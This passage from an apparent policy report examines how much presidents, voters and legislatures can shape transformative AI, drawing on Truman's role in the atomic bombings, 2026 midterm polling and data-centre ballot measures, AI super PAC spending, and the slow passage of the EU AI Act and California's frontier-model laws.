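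By 1945 the Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion, which Roosevelt had spent without a proper debate in Congress. Bernstein's essay *The Atomic Bombings Reconsidered* quotes a secret War Department report that predicted there would be no investigation if the project succeeded, and that if it failed, Congress would investigate nothing else. Any president who had the bomb and didn't use it would have had to explain the spending and the deaths of American soldiers while the war continued.

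### What Truman chose

In the traditional account, which comes largely from a 1947 article by Stimson, Truman weighed the bomb against an invasion of Japan and chose the bomb. Wellerstein doubts that Truman made such a decision at all. According to *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein argues that the project was already running on its own when Truman inherited it, and that Truman was content to leave it to the people in charge.

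Truman intervened once before Hiroshima, when he backed Stimson's wish to spare Kyoto, Japan's old capital and the planners' first choice of target. Wellerstein thinks Truman misunderstood even this decision and came away believing that Hiroshima was a military base rather than a city full of civilians.

The second bomb seems to have surprised Truman. The military had planned it for 11 August but moved it up to 9 August because of the weather, as Wellerstein recounts in *Were there alternatives to the atomic bombings?* (2015). The day after it destroyed Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody use another atomic bomb without his express permission. A third would have been ready about a week later. This was the clearest case of the president himself making a difference, and he could do so only once he understood what the military was doing.

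### Would Roosevelt have used the bomb?

Bernstein thinks Roosevelt would also have used the atomic bomb. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that, after "mature consideration", they might use it against Japan. Roosevelt would also have faced political pressure to justify the bomb's cost by using it. He had known about the project for years and would have been better placed than Truman to question his advisers, so he might have chosen a different target or waited longer before the second bomb. But the change of president probably made little difference to the basic decision to use the bomb.

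The historian Gar Alperovitz thought the change of president mattered more. In *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) he argued that Truman abandoned Roosevelt's cooperative approach to the Soviet Union and used the bomb largely to make Moscow easier to deal with. Bernstein agrees that American officials hoped for this effect, but considers it a secondary reason that strengthened a decision they would have made anyway. He also points out that Roosevelt himself had kept the bomb from the Soviets, perhaps to bargain with it later.

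### Would Roosevelt have shared control of it?

A different president might have mattered more for international control. The physicist Niels Bohr wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, and to negotiate shared control before an arms race began. He met Roosevelt on 26 August 1944 and left believing that the president agreed with him. The Supreme Court justice Felix Frankfurter had got the same impression several times. But less than four weeks after Bohr's meeting, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea in writing and decided to have Bohr watched in case he leaked secrets. Bernstein concludes that Roosevelt had been humouring his visitors, since he never took any step towards Bohr's plan.

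Truman's administration did make an offer. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, published a plan written mainly by David Lilienthal's panel, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant able to make material for bombs. The panel thought inspections alone would fail, because a country could secretly divert material from a plant it was allowed to have. Under the plan no country could have such a plant, so discovering one would itself be a warning.

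Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons first. The talks failed, and the Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949.

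Ross counts Baruch's appointment among Truman's missteps. Acheson disliked the changes too, and a president more interested in the details might have stuck to the original report. But that probably would not have been enough to secure an agreement. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and even the original report would have left the United States as the only country with nuclear weapons while the authority took shape. Truman could decide what the Americans offered, but an agreement also needed Soviet consent. In the model's terms, d may have been fairly high here, while c was low.

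The Democratic Party's decision to replace Vice President Henry Wallace with Truman on the ticket in July 1944 may have mattered more than Roosevelt's death. Wallace, who stayed in office until January 1945, had known about the bomb since 1941, but party leaders thought him too left-wing. Hardly any of those who voted for Roosevelt and Truman that November knew about the bomb. In September 1945, as a member of Truman's cabinet, Wallace argued for sharing scientific knowledge about atomic energy with the Soviets, and a year later Truman dismissed him for publicly opposing his policy towards them. As president, Wallace would have faced the same generals and Stalin, but he would almost certainly have tried a different approach.

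Wellerstein thinks Truman's greatest influence came later. Truman resisted giving the military custody of nuclear weapons, a position that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 supported, and he didn't use them in the Korean War. Wellerstein credits him with helping to establish the norm against using them. Ross finds this mostly persuasive, but wanted more evidence of Truman's influence on later presidents.

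The case therefore only partly fits the theory about new, urgent and secret decisions. Few people made the decision, but Truman, the new president, had little part in it. Secrecy gave influence to those who had been inside the project for years, and the urgency left Truman little time to catch up.

### How AI differs from the bomb

A president who took office in the middle of a takeoff could be in Truman's position. Only a few people in each company know what its unreleased models can do, and officials who had followed the technology for years would bring the president plans they had already made. The money already spent would again make development hard to stop. Both cases also involve rivalry with another great power and difficulty checking whether that power is keeping to an agreement.

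But the atomic bomb belonged to the government. Truman could halt the bombing with one order because only the US military had bombs, and it obeyed him. Private companies own the frontier AI models, and a president has no clear legal power to stop them from training new ones. The United States was also the only country with the bomb for four years, while Chinese companies already train capable models. Both differences limit what one president can do, especially to slow AI development.

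AI is also far less secret than the bomb was. Candidates can study it, hire advisers and promise policies years before taking office, so a new president need not be as ignorant as Truman was, and voters have at least a chance to choose between positions. Using the bomb was a single act on a known date, but decisions about AI come in a long series, many of which nobody will recognise as decisive at the time. A president therefore has more chances to intervene than Truman had before Hiroshima, but no obvious moment to do so.

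### From average growth to a single decision

Putting the growth estimates directly into the model would be a mistake. If leaders explain 24 percent of the variation in growth, a different leader doesn't necessarily have a 24 percent chance of changing the outcome of transformative AI. Growth over five years results from millions of decisions, most of which no leader makes. A single decision, such as whether to bomb a third city or release a dangerous model, is different, and it might not show up in the growth figures unless it led to catastrophe.

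Averages also tend to miss rare events. Suppose, as an invented example, that the choice of leader is decisive in one term out of 100 and makes no difference in the rest. A sample of 22 democratic leaders would then have about an 80 percent chance (0.99^22) of containing no decisive term, so a study of them would most likely find no effect. The lack of a measurable effect in democracies is therefore only weak evidence about whether the choice of leader will matter in the term when the decisive choices on AI are made.

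But this argument only shows that a large effect is possible. The presidential term that began in January 1945 was among the most consequential in American history, yet Truman's replacing Roosevelt that April seems to have changed very little about the use of the bomb. The studies are more useful for judging which kinds of choices depend on the leader. Rival parties differ a great deal in how they vote, but much less in what they achieve when competitors or institutions constrain them. For AI, this suggests a fairly high d for rules that a president can impose alone and a low c for anything that also requires China to agree.

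## Do voters decide elections on AI?

Presidents of rival parties would probably impose different rules on AI developers, but voters have a deliberate say over AI only if some of them vote with it in mind. Hardly anybody did in 2024, but before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, candidates across the country argued about AI, especially the data centres it runs on. Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive Democrats in the House, called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026). Whether he was right depends less on what voters think of AI than on how much it mattered to them when they chose a candidate.

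### What Americans think of AI

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm, surveyed 6,594 people in March and found that 57 percent thought AI was advancing too fast, 26 percent thought the pace was about right, and 2 percent thought it was too slow. But 44 percent were optimistic about AI's future and 41 percent were pessimistic, so many people who want a slower pace don't expect AI to turn out badly.

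Democrats are more worried than Republicans about AI's effect on the economy. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey from February and March, 47 percent of Democrats expected AI to harm the US economy over the next ten years and 13 percent expected it to help. Republicans were evenly split, at 27 percent each. Concern about AI's effect on the environment is also growing faster among Democrats. Ramakrishnan and Sanders reported in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) that 53 percent of Americans were very or extremely concerned about it, up from 41 percent a year earlier, and that Democrats accounted for much of the increase.

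Opposition to data centres is stronger and comes from both parties. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 percent opposed building them in their own community, including 76 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026), published in late October, found that half of Americans opposed a data centre within three miles of their home, up from 28 percent in January.

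Voters' views on AI don't give them a clear reason to choose one party over the other. An early survey in Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* found that 25 percent trusted Republicans more to handle AI and 23 percent trusted Democrats more. Most people trusted neither or didn't know.

### How much weight voters give it

When pollsters ask voters to choose a single issue, hardly any choose AI. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites a *New York Times*/Siena poll from October in which less than 1 percent said AI and data centres mattered most to their vote. In an NBC News poll that month, 3 percent chose AI data centres, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked voters to name the one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss, in their own words. The economy came first with 29 percent,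 and fewer than 4 percent named AI.

In NBC's exit poll results from election day, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, which seems to show that AI influenced many votes.

| Poll | What it asked about | Share for AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*/Siena, October 2026 | Most important issue for the vote for Congress | under 1% |
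| NBC News, October 2026 | Most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| Pew Research Center, July 2026 | The one issue candidates should discuss, in the voter's own words | under 4% |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Whether AI and data centres were a factor in the vote | 56% crucial or major |

These results are compatible, because a voter can call any number of issues crucial but can have only one top issue. In the same exit poll, nearly nine in ten voters called the cost of living a crucial or major factor, according to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*. Most voters said AI mattered when asked, but the poll doesn't measure how many would have voted differently if nobody had mentioned AI during the campaign.

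AI became more important to voters during 2026. In December 2025, it was not among the ten problems that Americans most often wanted the government to work on, according to AP-NORC's *2026* (2025). Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that in April only 6 percent of senior congressional staff expected AI and data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, compared with 93 percent for inflation. Navigator's surveys reportedly show the share of people who call AI a priority rising from 7 to 21 percent, a large increase that would still leave about four in five who do not.

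### Who were the 56 percent?

The 56 percent consists of 23 percent who called AI and data centres crucial and 33 percent who called them a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Accounts of this group's politics are less clear. The political scientist Barbara Trish (2026) wrote in *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* that about two-thirds were Democrats and one-third Republicans.

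That can't be right if "Democrats" means people who identify with the party. ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) gives the tables from the exit poll that the television networks and the Associated Press shared. Only 34 percent of voters called themselves Democrats. Even if all of them had called AI crucial or major, they would make up just 61 percent of the group (34 / 56). Counting independents who lean towards a party raises the Democrats to 48 percent of voters, but a split of two-thirds to one-third would still leave no room for independents who lean towards neither. The numbers make much more sense if two-thirds of the group *voted* for Democrats.

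On that reading, Democrats won about 67 percent of voters who thought AI was a crucial or major factor and about 38 percent of the rest. The tables imply that Democrats won about 54 percent of the House vote. The first group made up 56 percent of voters, so two-thirds of it contributed about 37 percentage points, which leaves 17 points from the other 44 percent.

The 29-point gap for AI may not reflect a large effect, because the gap for the war with Iran is about the same size. Hot Air's *What the Exit Polls Say About Why Republicans Lost* (2026) quotes a social media post that gives the exit poll's figures for the war. According to the post, 74 percent of voters called the war a crucial or major factor, and 62 percent of them voted Democratic. Democrats would then have won only about 31 percent of the rest, a gap of 31 points. Many voters who were unhappy with the government probably called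 almost every complaint a major factor. If so, the gap for any one issue is weak evidence that the issue changed votes.

The state results give another reason for doubt. Data centres were a central issue in Ohio's Senate race, yet voters there were about as likely as voters nationally to call AI and data centres a crucial or major factor (55 percent). The figure was 53 percent in Mississippi and 57 percent in Texas, according to the Cato Institute. If campaigns had made many more people vote on AI, the differences between states would probably be larger.

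### The votes on data centres

In some places voters could decide on data centres directly. The election encyclopedia Ballotpedia and the broadcaster CNBC counted 41 local measures to restrict data centres in ten states, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Voters passed 40 and rejected one, in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people where a project was already under way.

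Other accounts give different totals:

- Reason, writing the day after the election, reported two defeats instead of one.
- Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) has the same 40 of 41, but in 13 states.
- The news service Stateline used a separate tracker, which late on election night had 33 measures passed or ahead and about a dozen still to count.
- NDTV Profit reported that 43 cities had voted for restrictions.

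The figures differ partly because the early reports came out before officials had finished counting votes. The trackers also seem to have included different measures. Some measures only advised officials to act, and one list included a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage. Ballotpedia's figure is the best supported, but the industry lost nearly everywhere by any of these figures.

Ohio had 21 of the measures. Truthout counted 11 municipalities there that banned data centres outright and seven that tightened their rules. The restrictions won by an average of 49 percentage points and passed in both conservative and liberal towns. In Edgewater, Florida, which leans heavily Republican, 77 percent voted for a ban.

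These are the clearest results of the election because voters decided a single issue. They are not a representative sample of the country, since such measures tend to reach the ballot where residents have already organised against a project.

### The money

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates, fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future began in August 2025 and copied the approach of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which rewards allies in both parties and spends heavily against critics. Leading the Future's largest donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. The network wants one national framework for AI, which in practice would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. It has separate affiliates for supporting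 Democrats and Republicans.

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later to oppose it. Public First supports transparency rules for frontier developers and opposes federal preemption. Its nonprofit arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News. HR NEWS (2026), summarising an investigation by The Intercept, reports that Anthropic gave its money on the condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections. The newsletter also notes that both sides have a commercial interest, so this was partly a dispute between AI companies.

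| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Of these, how many won | 41 | 10 |
| Win rate | 85% | 59% |
| Spending on general-election races by 26 October | $7.4 million | $1.1 million |

The first four rows come from NDTV Profit, which took Public First's total from the group itself. Two races involving Leading the Future's candidates were still undecided at the time. The last row comes from The Intercept's analysis of federal records.

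That analysis found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and then largely stopped. Only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Primaries are a sensible target for such groups because few people vote in them and, in a safe seat, the primary effectively decides who goes to Congress. But Leading the Future still had $34 million in late October, which suggests that it also doubted its help would be welcome.

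Its allies made one big exception, in South Carolina. Building the Future, a new super PAC with close links to the network, spent $4.8 million there in the final weeks trying to save the Republican senator Darline Graham, according to Miller and colleagues. NDTV Profit puts the spending at more than $4.1 million. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

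These sums were not enormous by the standards of 2026. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million and Fairshake $166 million, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Fairshake used $64 million of that against Sherrod Brown, who won Ohio's Senate seat anyway.

### Alex Bores

The most expensive fight over AI took place in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. The incumbent, Jerry Nadler, was retiring. Alex Bores, a state Assembly member running for the seat, had written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models, and Leading the Future chose him as its first target.

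Its network spent about $8.2 million against him, and Public First's spent about $13.2 million for him. (NDTV Profit reports $8 million and $15 million.) His main rival was Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member. Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg endorsed Lasher, and a Bloomberg-backed super PAC spent another $10 million supporting him.

Bores lost on 23 June. With 85 percent of the vote counted, Lasher had 39.1 percent, Bores 35 percent and Jack Schlossberg 11 percent.

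The industry's money may not have decided the result. Lasher had the support of the party's leaders in the state, and might have won by more if Leading the Future had stayed out of the race. The Intercept reported that many observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by letting him run as an enemy of the AI industry. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", though he has an obvious reason to say so. The vote count can't show whether the attacks helped him, because nobody knows how he would have done without them or without Public First's money.

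The consequences for Leading the Future are easier to see. Many OpenAI employees objected to the group's part in the race, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. In October Ron Conway, the only Democrat among the group's named donors, distanced himself from it and said he would not give again.

### Why a win rate does not show an effect

Leading the Future's 85 percent win rate mostly reflects which candidates the group chose. Measuring the effect of its spending would require comparing how many of those candidates won with how many would have won without the money.

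Suppose, with invented numbers, that 42 of the group's 48 candidates ran in safe seats and each had a 97 percent chance of winning, while the other six each had a 50 percent chance. We would then expect about 44 to win even if the group had spent nothing (42 × 0.97 + 6 × 0.5 = 43.7), so a result of 41 would be slightly disappointing. The true chances are unknown, but Miller and colleagues confirm that the group's general-election candidates mostly ran in seats their parties considered safe.

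Public First's 10 wins out of 17 could be the better result if its candidates had harder races, though it may look weaker. If each candidate had an even chance, the expected number of wins would be 8.5, with a standard deviation of about 2, so luck could easily account for 10.

Campaign spending can also look harmful when it goes to candidates who are already struggling. The industry's allies spent heavily on Graham because she was in trouble, so her defeat is poor evidence that their support hurt her. A tally of the candidates a group backed also leaves out those it opposed, and Leading the Future's best-known success was its campaign against Bores.

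Election results may be the wrong measure of a super PAC's influence. Legislators who never face its advertisements may still avoid proposing AI rules for fear of becoming its next target. That fear may have weakened after November. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, thinks members of Congress will now be "much more frightened" of voters than of the industry's spending. Even candidates who accept the industry's help don't always support its positions. Leading the Future's network spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI regulation.

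### Did AI change the result?

Democrats had good reason to expect gains regardless of AI. The president's party has lost House seats in every midterm since 1938 except those of 1998 and 2002. Republicans lost about 40 in 2018, during Trump's first term, when AI was not an issue.

In the 2026 midterms, the president was unpopular and prices were high. In the AP Voter Poll, about six in ten voters disapproved of Trump's performance, and about four in ten meant their vote for Congress as a vote against him, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 midterms approach economy is front and center* (2026) had found a similar share in July, 42 percent. The war with Iran had pushed up fuel prices, and petrol cost more than on any previous election day. CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on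 Mr. Trump".

There is some evidence that data centres mattered as well. In the August survey, people who opposed them were more likely to intend to vote Democratic, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But the survey measured intentions, not votes, and cause and effect could run the other way. Trump had praised data centres loudly, so people who had turned against him for other reasons might then have turned against data centres. The campaign group Climate Power reported that Democrats led by 21 points on the issue among voters in battleground areas in an exit poll by Hart Research, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). But Climate Power wants Democrats to campaign on the subject, and a party can lead on an issue without gaining votes from it.

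The evidence from the campaigns is mixed. In an internal memo, Republican strategists called data centres "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck", referring to Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio who lost to Brown. But Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Reason's explanation is that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so the issue no longer set the parties apart. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more willing to run such advertisements. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters opposed having a data centre nearby but still voted mainly for Republicans.

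AI seems unlikely to have decided the Ohio race. With 99 percent of the vote counted, Brown led by about 223,000. Each voter who switches parties changes the margin by two votes, so the result would have been a tie if roughly 112,000 of his voters, or 2.4 percent of everyone who voted, had chosen Husted instead. If 3 percent of Ohioans considered AI data centres the most important issue, as in NBC's national poll, AI could have decided the race only if about four in five of them had switched to Brown because of it. Many of them must have been Democrats already. In the Texas Senate race, which the Democrat James Talarico won by 12 points, about 6 percent of voters would have had to switch because of AI for it to decide the result.

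The calculation may understate AI's influence, because an issue can tip an undecided voter without being that voter's main concern. AI might have made the difference in a close race. But the evidence that it determined control of the House or Senate is weak, and prices, the war and Trump's unpopularity are enough to explain the result.

### Voting against a data centre

People who reject a data centre are not necessarily voting on advanced AI. When respondents to the August survey explained their opposition in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10 percent utility bills. Thirteen percent expressed distrust of AI or the industry.

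A writer for Reason argues that electricity prices are the main concern about data centres, so anger about data centres adds to anger about the cost of living. If so, data centres mattered more than the 3 percent who named them as their top issue suggests. But a voter who wants lower electricity bills might be satisfied if developers paid for their own power plants, which would do nothing about dangerous models.

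Views on data centres are partly tied to views on AI. CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good were more likely to oppose a local data centre than those who expected it to help society. Some people may treat a data centre as a symbol of AI because it is the only part of the industry they can see.

The restrictions could affect transformative AI by slowing the growth of computing power. Texas accounts for about a quarter of the US data centre capacity due to open by 2030, and its next governor, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium on construction. Analysts expect many projects to move to other states, and the Cato Institute notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia. A delay would matter if computing power is what limits frontier developers, but few of the voters who backed the restrictions seem to have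 been trying to change when transformative AI arrives.

### What politicians can learn from a vote

Elections are a good way to remove someone whose record voters dislike, but a poor way to tell the winner what to do about AI. A voter with opinions on ten yes-or-no questions could hold any of 1,024 combinations of views, but a ballot with two candidates offers only two choices. Someone who voted for Brown because of data centres did not indicate whether the government should see new models 14, 30 or 90 days before release, the periods debated before Trump's executive order in June. Even the Bores primary, where one candidate had written an AI safety law, was not a referendum on that law.

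Winners can therefore interpret the result as they like. Casar thinks the new House majority must protect Americans from "AI billionaires". Leading the Future also claimed successes, and its spokesman said anyone serious about regulation should build a broad coalition. What the new Congress can pass is a separate matter from what voters wanted.

Voters may have had more influence before the election than through it. Politicians who fear losing can change their policies before the vote, and many did so on data centres. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, promised in 2025 to make the state the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he said it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. In Pennsylvania, the Democratic governor Josh Shapiro imposed new rules after his Republican opponent called him too favourable to technology companies. Brookings' *Why data centers are a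 top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes a *Washington Post* study of candidates' online posts from 2024 to 2026. The study found that both parties had moved from praising data centres to criticising them, and that Republicans had become more negative than Democrats.

This is roughly what the median voter model predicts, and it makes d, the chance that a rival would choose differently, smaller for data centres than it was a year earlier. Rivals may still differ more in practice than in their speeches. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that Texas was still issuing some permits after Abbott announced his pause. Hinojosa, who went on to beat Abbott, called it a pause "in name only".

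Public pressure of this kind works best on things people can see, such as a building or an electricity bill, and is much weaker on what a developer does with an unreleased model. It also had less effect on Trump, who cannot run for president again and kept praising data centres while his party's candidates backed away from them. Voters could punish Republicans in Congress for that, but Trump keeps his executive powers over AI until January 2029.

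## Can legislatures make rules before the technology has moved on?

Even if Congress knew exactly what voters wanted on AI, it would need time to turn that into law. Members have to draft, negotiate and pass a bill, and they usually give companies months or years to prepare. If frontier models change a great deal in the meantime, the law may come too late or regulate the wrong thing. When an officeholder's choice needs a statute, this delay lowers c, the chance that the choice takes effect and alters the outcome.

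### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the pacing problem as a mismatch between the best AI systems, which improve significantly from month to month, and major laws, which typically take years to draft, negotiate and implement. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) adds that countries also regulate at different times, which can leave gaps between their rules.

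In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 European experts on AI policy in mid-2024. Of those who answered the question, 81 percent thought AI would probably develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. The researchers had invited 203 people, and hardly anyone from industry replied, so the result is better evidence of what policy specialists believe than of what will happen.

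Legislatures may not be able to keep up with a technology just by starting earlier, for a reason David Collingridge gave in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. Once the effects are clear, businesses and users depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma. Ojanen and colleagues suggest ChatGPT as an example, because it spread widely even though large language models are hard to reconcile with European data protection law.

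Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, and governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

A legislature can do something useful before it knows enough to regulate AI in detail. It can require developers to disclose things that only they know, such as what went wrong during training and what their unreleased models can do. This can quickly fill some of the gaps in what legislators know, though a law can't do much about what nobody knows, such as how to predict a model's behaviour reliably from tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes the related point that carefully designed policy can speed up the research that later policy depends on.

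### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, when most AI products did one job. The draft sorted AI systems by intended use. It banned a few uses, imposed duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and left most others alone. A model that can screen applicants, write software and answer medical questions has no single intended use, so it did not fit this scheme.

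National governments began adding provisions on general-purpose AI to the EU's draft AI Act in late 2021. They agreed on a joint position in December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for "foundation models", the large models behind products like ChatGPT. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models that November, and negotiators settled the dispute only in a long session in December.

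The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Their developers must document them and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open models. Developers must also test a model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents if it poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

The Act became law on 1 August 2024. The duties for general-purpose models applied a year later, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the Act. The high-risk duties, the core of the original draft, still don't apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but that July the EU postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards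 that companies were supposed to follow were not ready.

The delay was shorter than five years for general-purpose models, because the first full attempt to cover them was the governments' position of December 2022. Enforcement came 44 months later. The slow process also had an advantage, because if the EU had passed the 2021 draft within a year, the law would have contained nothing designed for ChatGPT.

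The experts Ojanen and colleagues surveyed disagreed about whether the finished Act would last. About a third thought its risk-based approach would probably prove future-proof, a quarter thought it probably wouldn't, and the rest were neutral. They agreed much more about enforcement. 84 percent rated sufficient resources for the enforcing authorities as important to keeping the Act up to date, a higher share than for any other factor.

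### California's two bills

California moved faster, partly because it asked for less. Scott Wiener, then a state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also asked a group of academics for advice, which led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

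Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It contains no audit or shutdown requirements and no general duty to prevent catastrophes. The law took effect in January 2026, 23 months after Wiener introduced SB 1047.

The extra year changed some minds. Dean Ball, later the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53. According to a summary of his interview with Robert Wiblin, the abilities of new "reasoning models" had impressed him. Because of the veto, California got a law that had broader support and better evidence behind it but was much weaker. Nobody can yet show whether the stronger duties in SB 1047 would have prevented any serious harm, so it is too early to judge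 whether this was a good exchange.

### How far AI moves while a law is in the making

One way to measure the cost of delay is to ask how much AI improves between a proposal and the day it applies. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that a model completes at a given success rate. If it doubles every D months and a law takes L months, then

growth during the delay = 2^(L/D)

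METR's long-run estimate is that the length of tasks the best AI models can complete doubles about every seven months, and several recent estimates are close to four months. If the best models could manage one-hour tasks when a two-year Congress opened, they would manage tasks of about 11 hours by the time it closed at the seven-month rate, or 64 hours at the four-month rate.

The same calculation for actual laws, with a doubling time of seven months, gives these results:

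| Law | First proposed | Applies from | Delay | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 (enforcement) | 63 months | about 500-fold |
| EU duties for high-risk uses such as hiring | April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 months | about 2,500-fold |
| California's SB 1047, then SB 53 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 months | about 10-fold |
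| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | about 9-fold |

For the two state laws, a doubling time of four months may be closer to what happened, and it gives growth of around 50-fold.

These numbers are an uncertain measure of how far the law has fallen behind. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) draws the pacing problem as an exponential curve for AI pulling away from a straight line for institutions. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the gap between capability and control need not be growing, even if important changes in AI reach users faster than society can respond to each one. Whether it grows also depends on the size of the changes, the existing safety margin, and how quickly safeguards improve. Developers can update some safeguards without waiting for a legislature.

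Time horizons also come from tests, mostly on software tasks, and a model with a time horizon 64 times as long is not 64 times as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models tuned to sound warm made errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories, 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the original models, yet scored about the same on standard tests.

Most importantly, the arithmetic leaves out how the law is written. A duty to report serious incidents makes as much sense for a model that works for 64 hours as for one that works for an hour. One of the European experts argued that the purpose of regulation is to set out values that new technologies must meet, so it does not have to change whenever the technologies do. A threshold of 10^25 operations becomes outdated much faster because, like the one in Biden's order, it counts only the computing power used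 in training. Growth in the time horizon is therefore a better guide to how outdated the legislators' evidence will be than to how useless their law will be.

### The bills before the 120th Congress

The next test begins in January 2027, when the 120th Congress convenes with Democrats in control of both chambers and Trump still president. Members have many proposals. The table draws on Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), and the National Law Review.

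| Bill | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Require incident reports, outside audits and safety assessments; let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | In House committees since July; one sponsor is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Make companies keep the ability to shut down their systems; let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown in certain catastrophes | Representative Ted Lieu plans to push for it |
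| CLAIM Act | Make developers liable for harm their AI causes through conduct that would be unlawful for a person | Discussion draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new safety agency exists | Introduced in both chambers in September |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China | Possible addition to the annual defence bill |

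Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so sponsors must reintroduce any that have not passed by early January. The FRONTIER Act has been in committee since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

Democrats will have 56 of the 100 senators and at least 259 of the 435 House members. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a bill by refusing to end debate, so a bill that every Democrat supports still needs four Republican senators. If Trump vetoes it, Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him. With everyone voting, that takes 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. A simple majority of the Senate could abolish the filibuster, but Trump could still veto bills.

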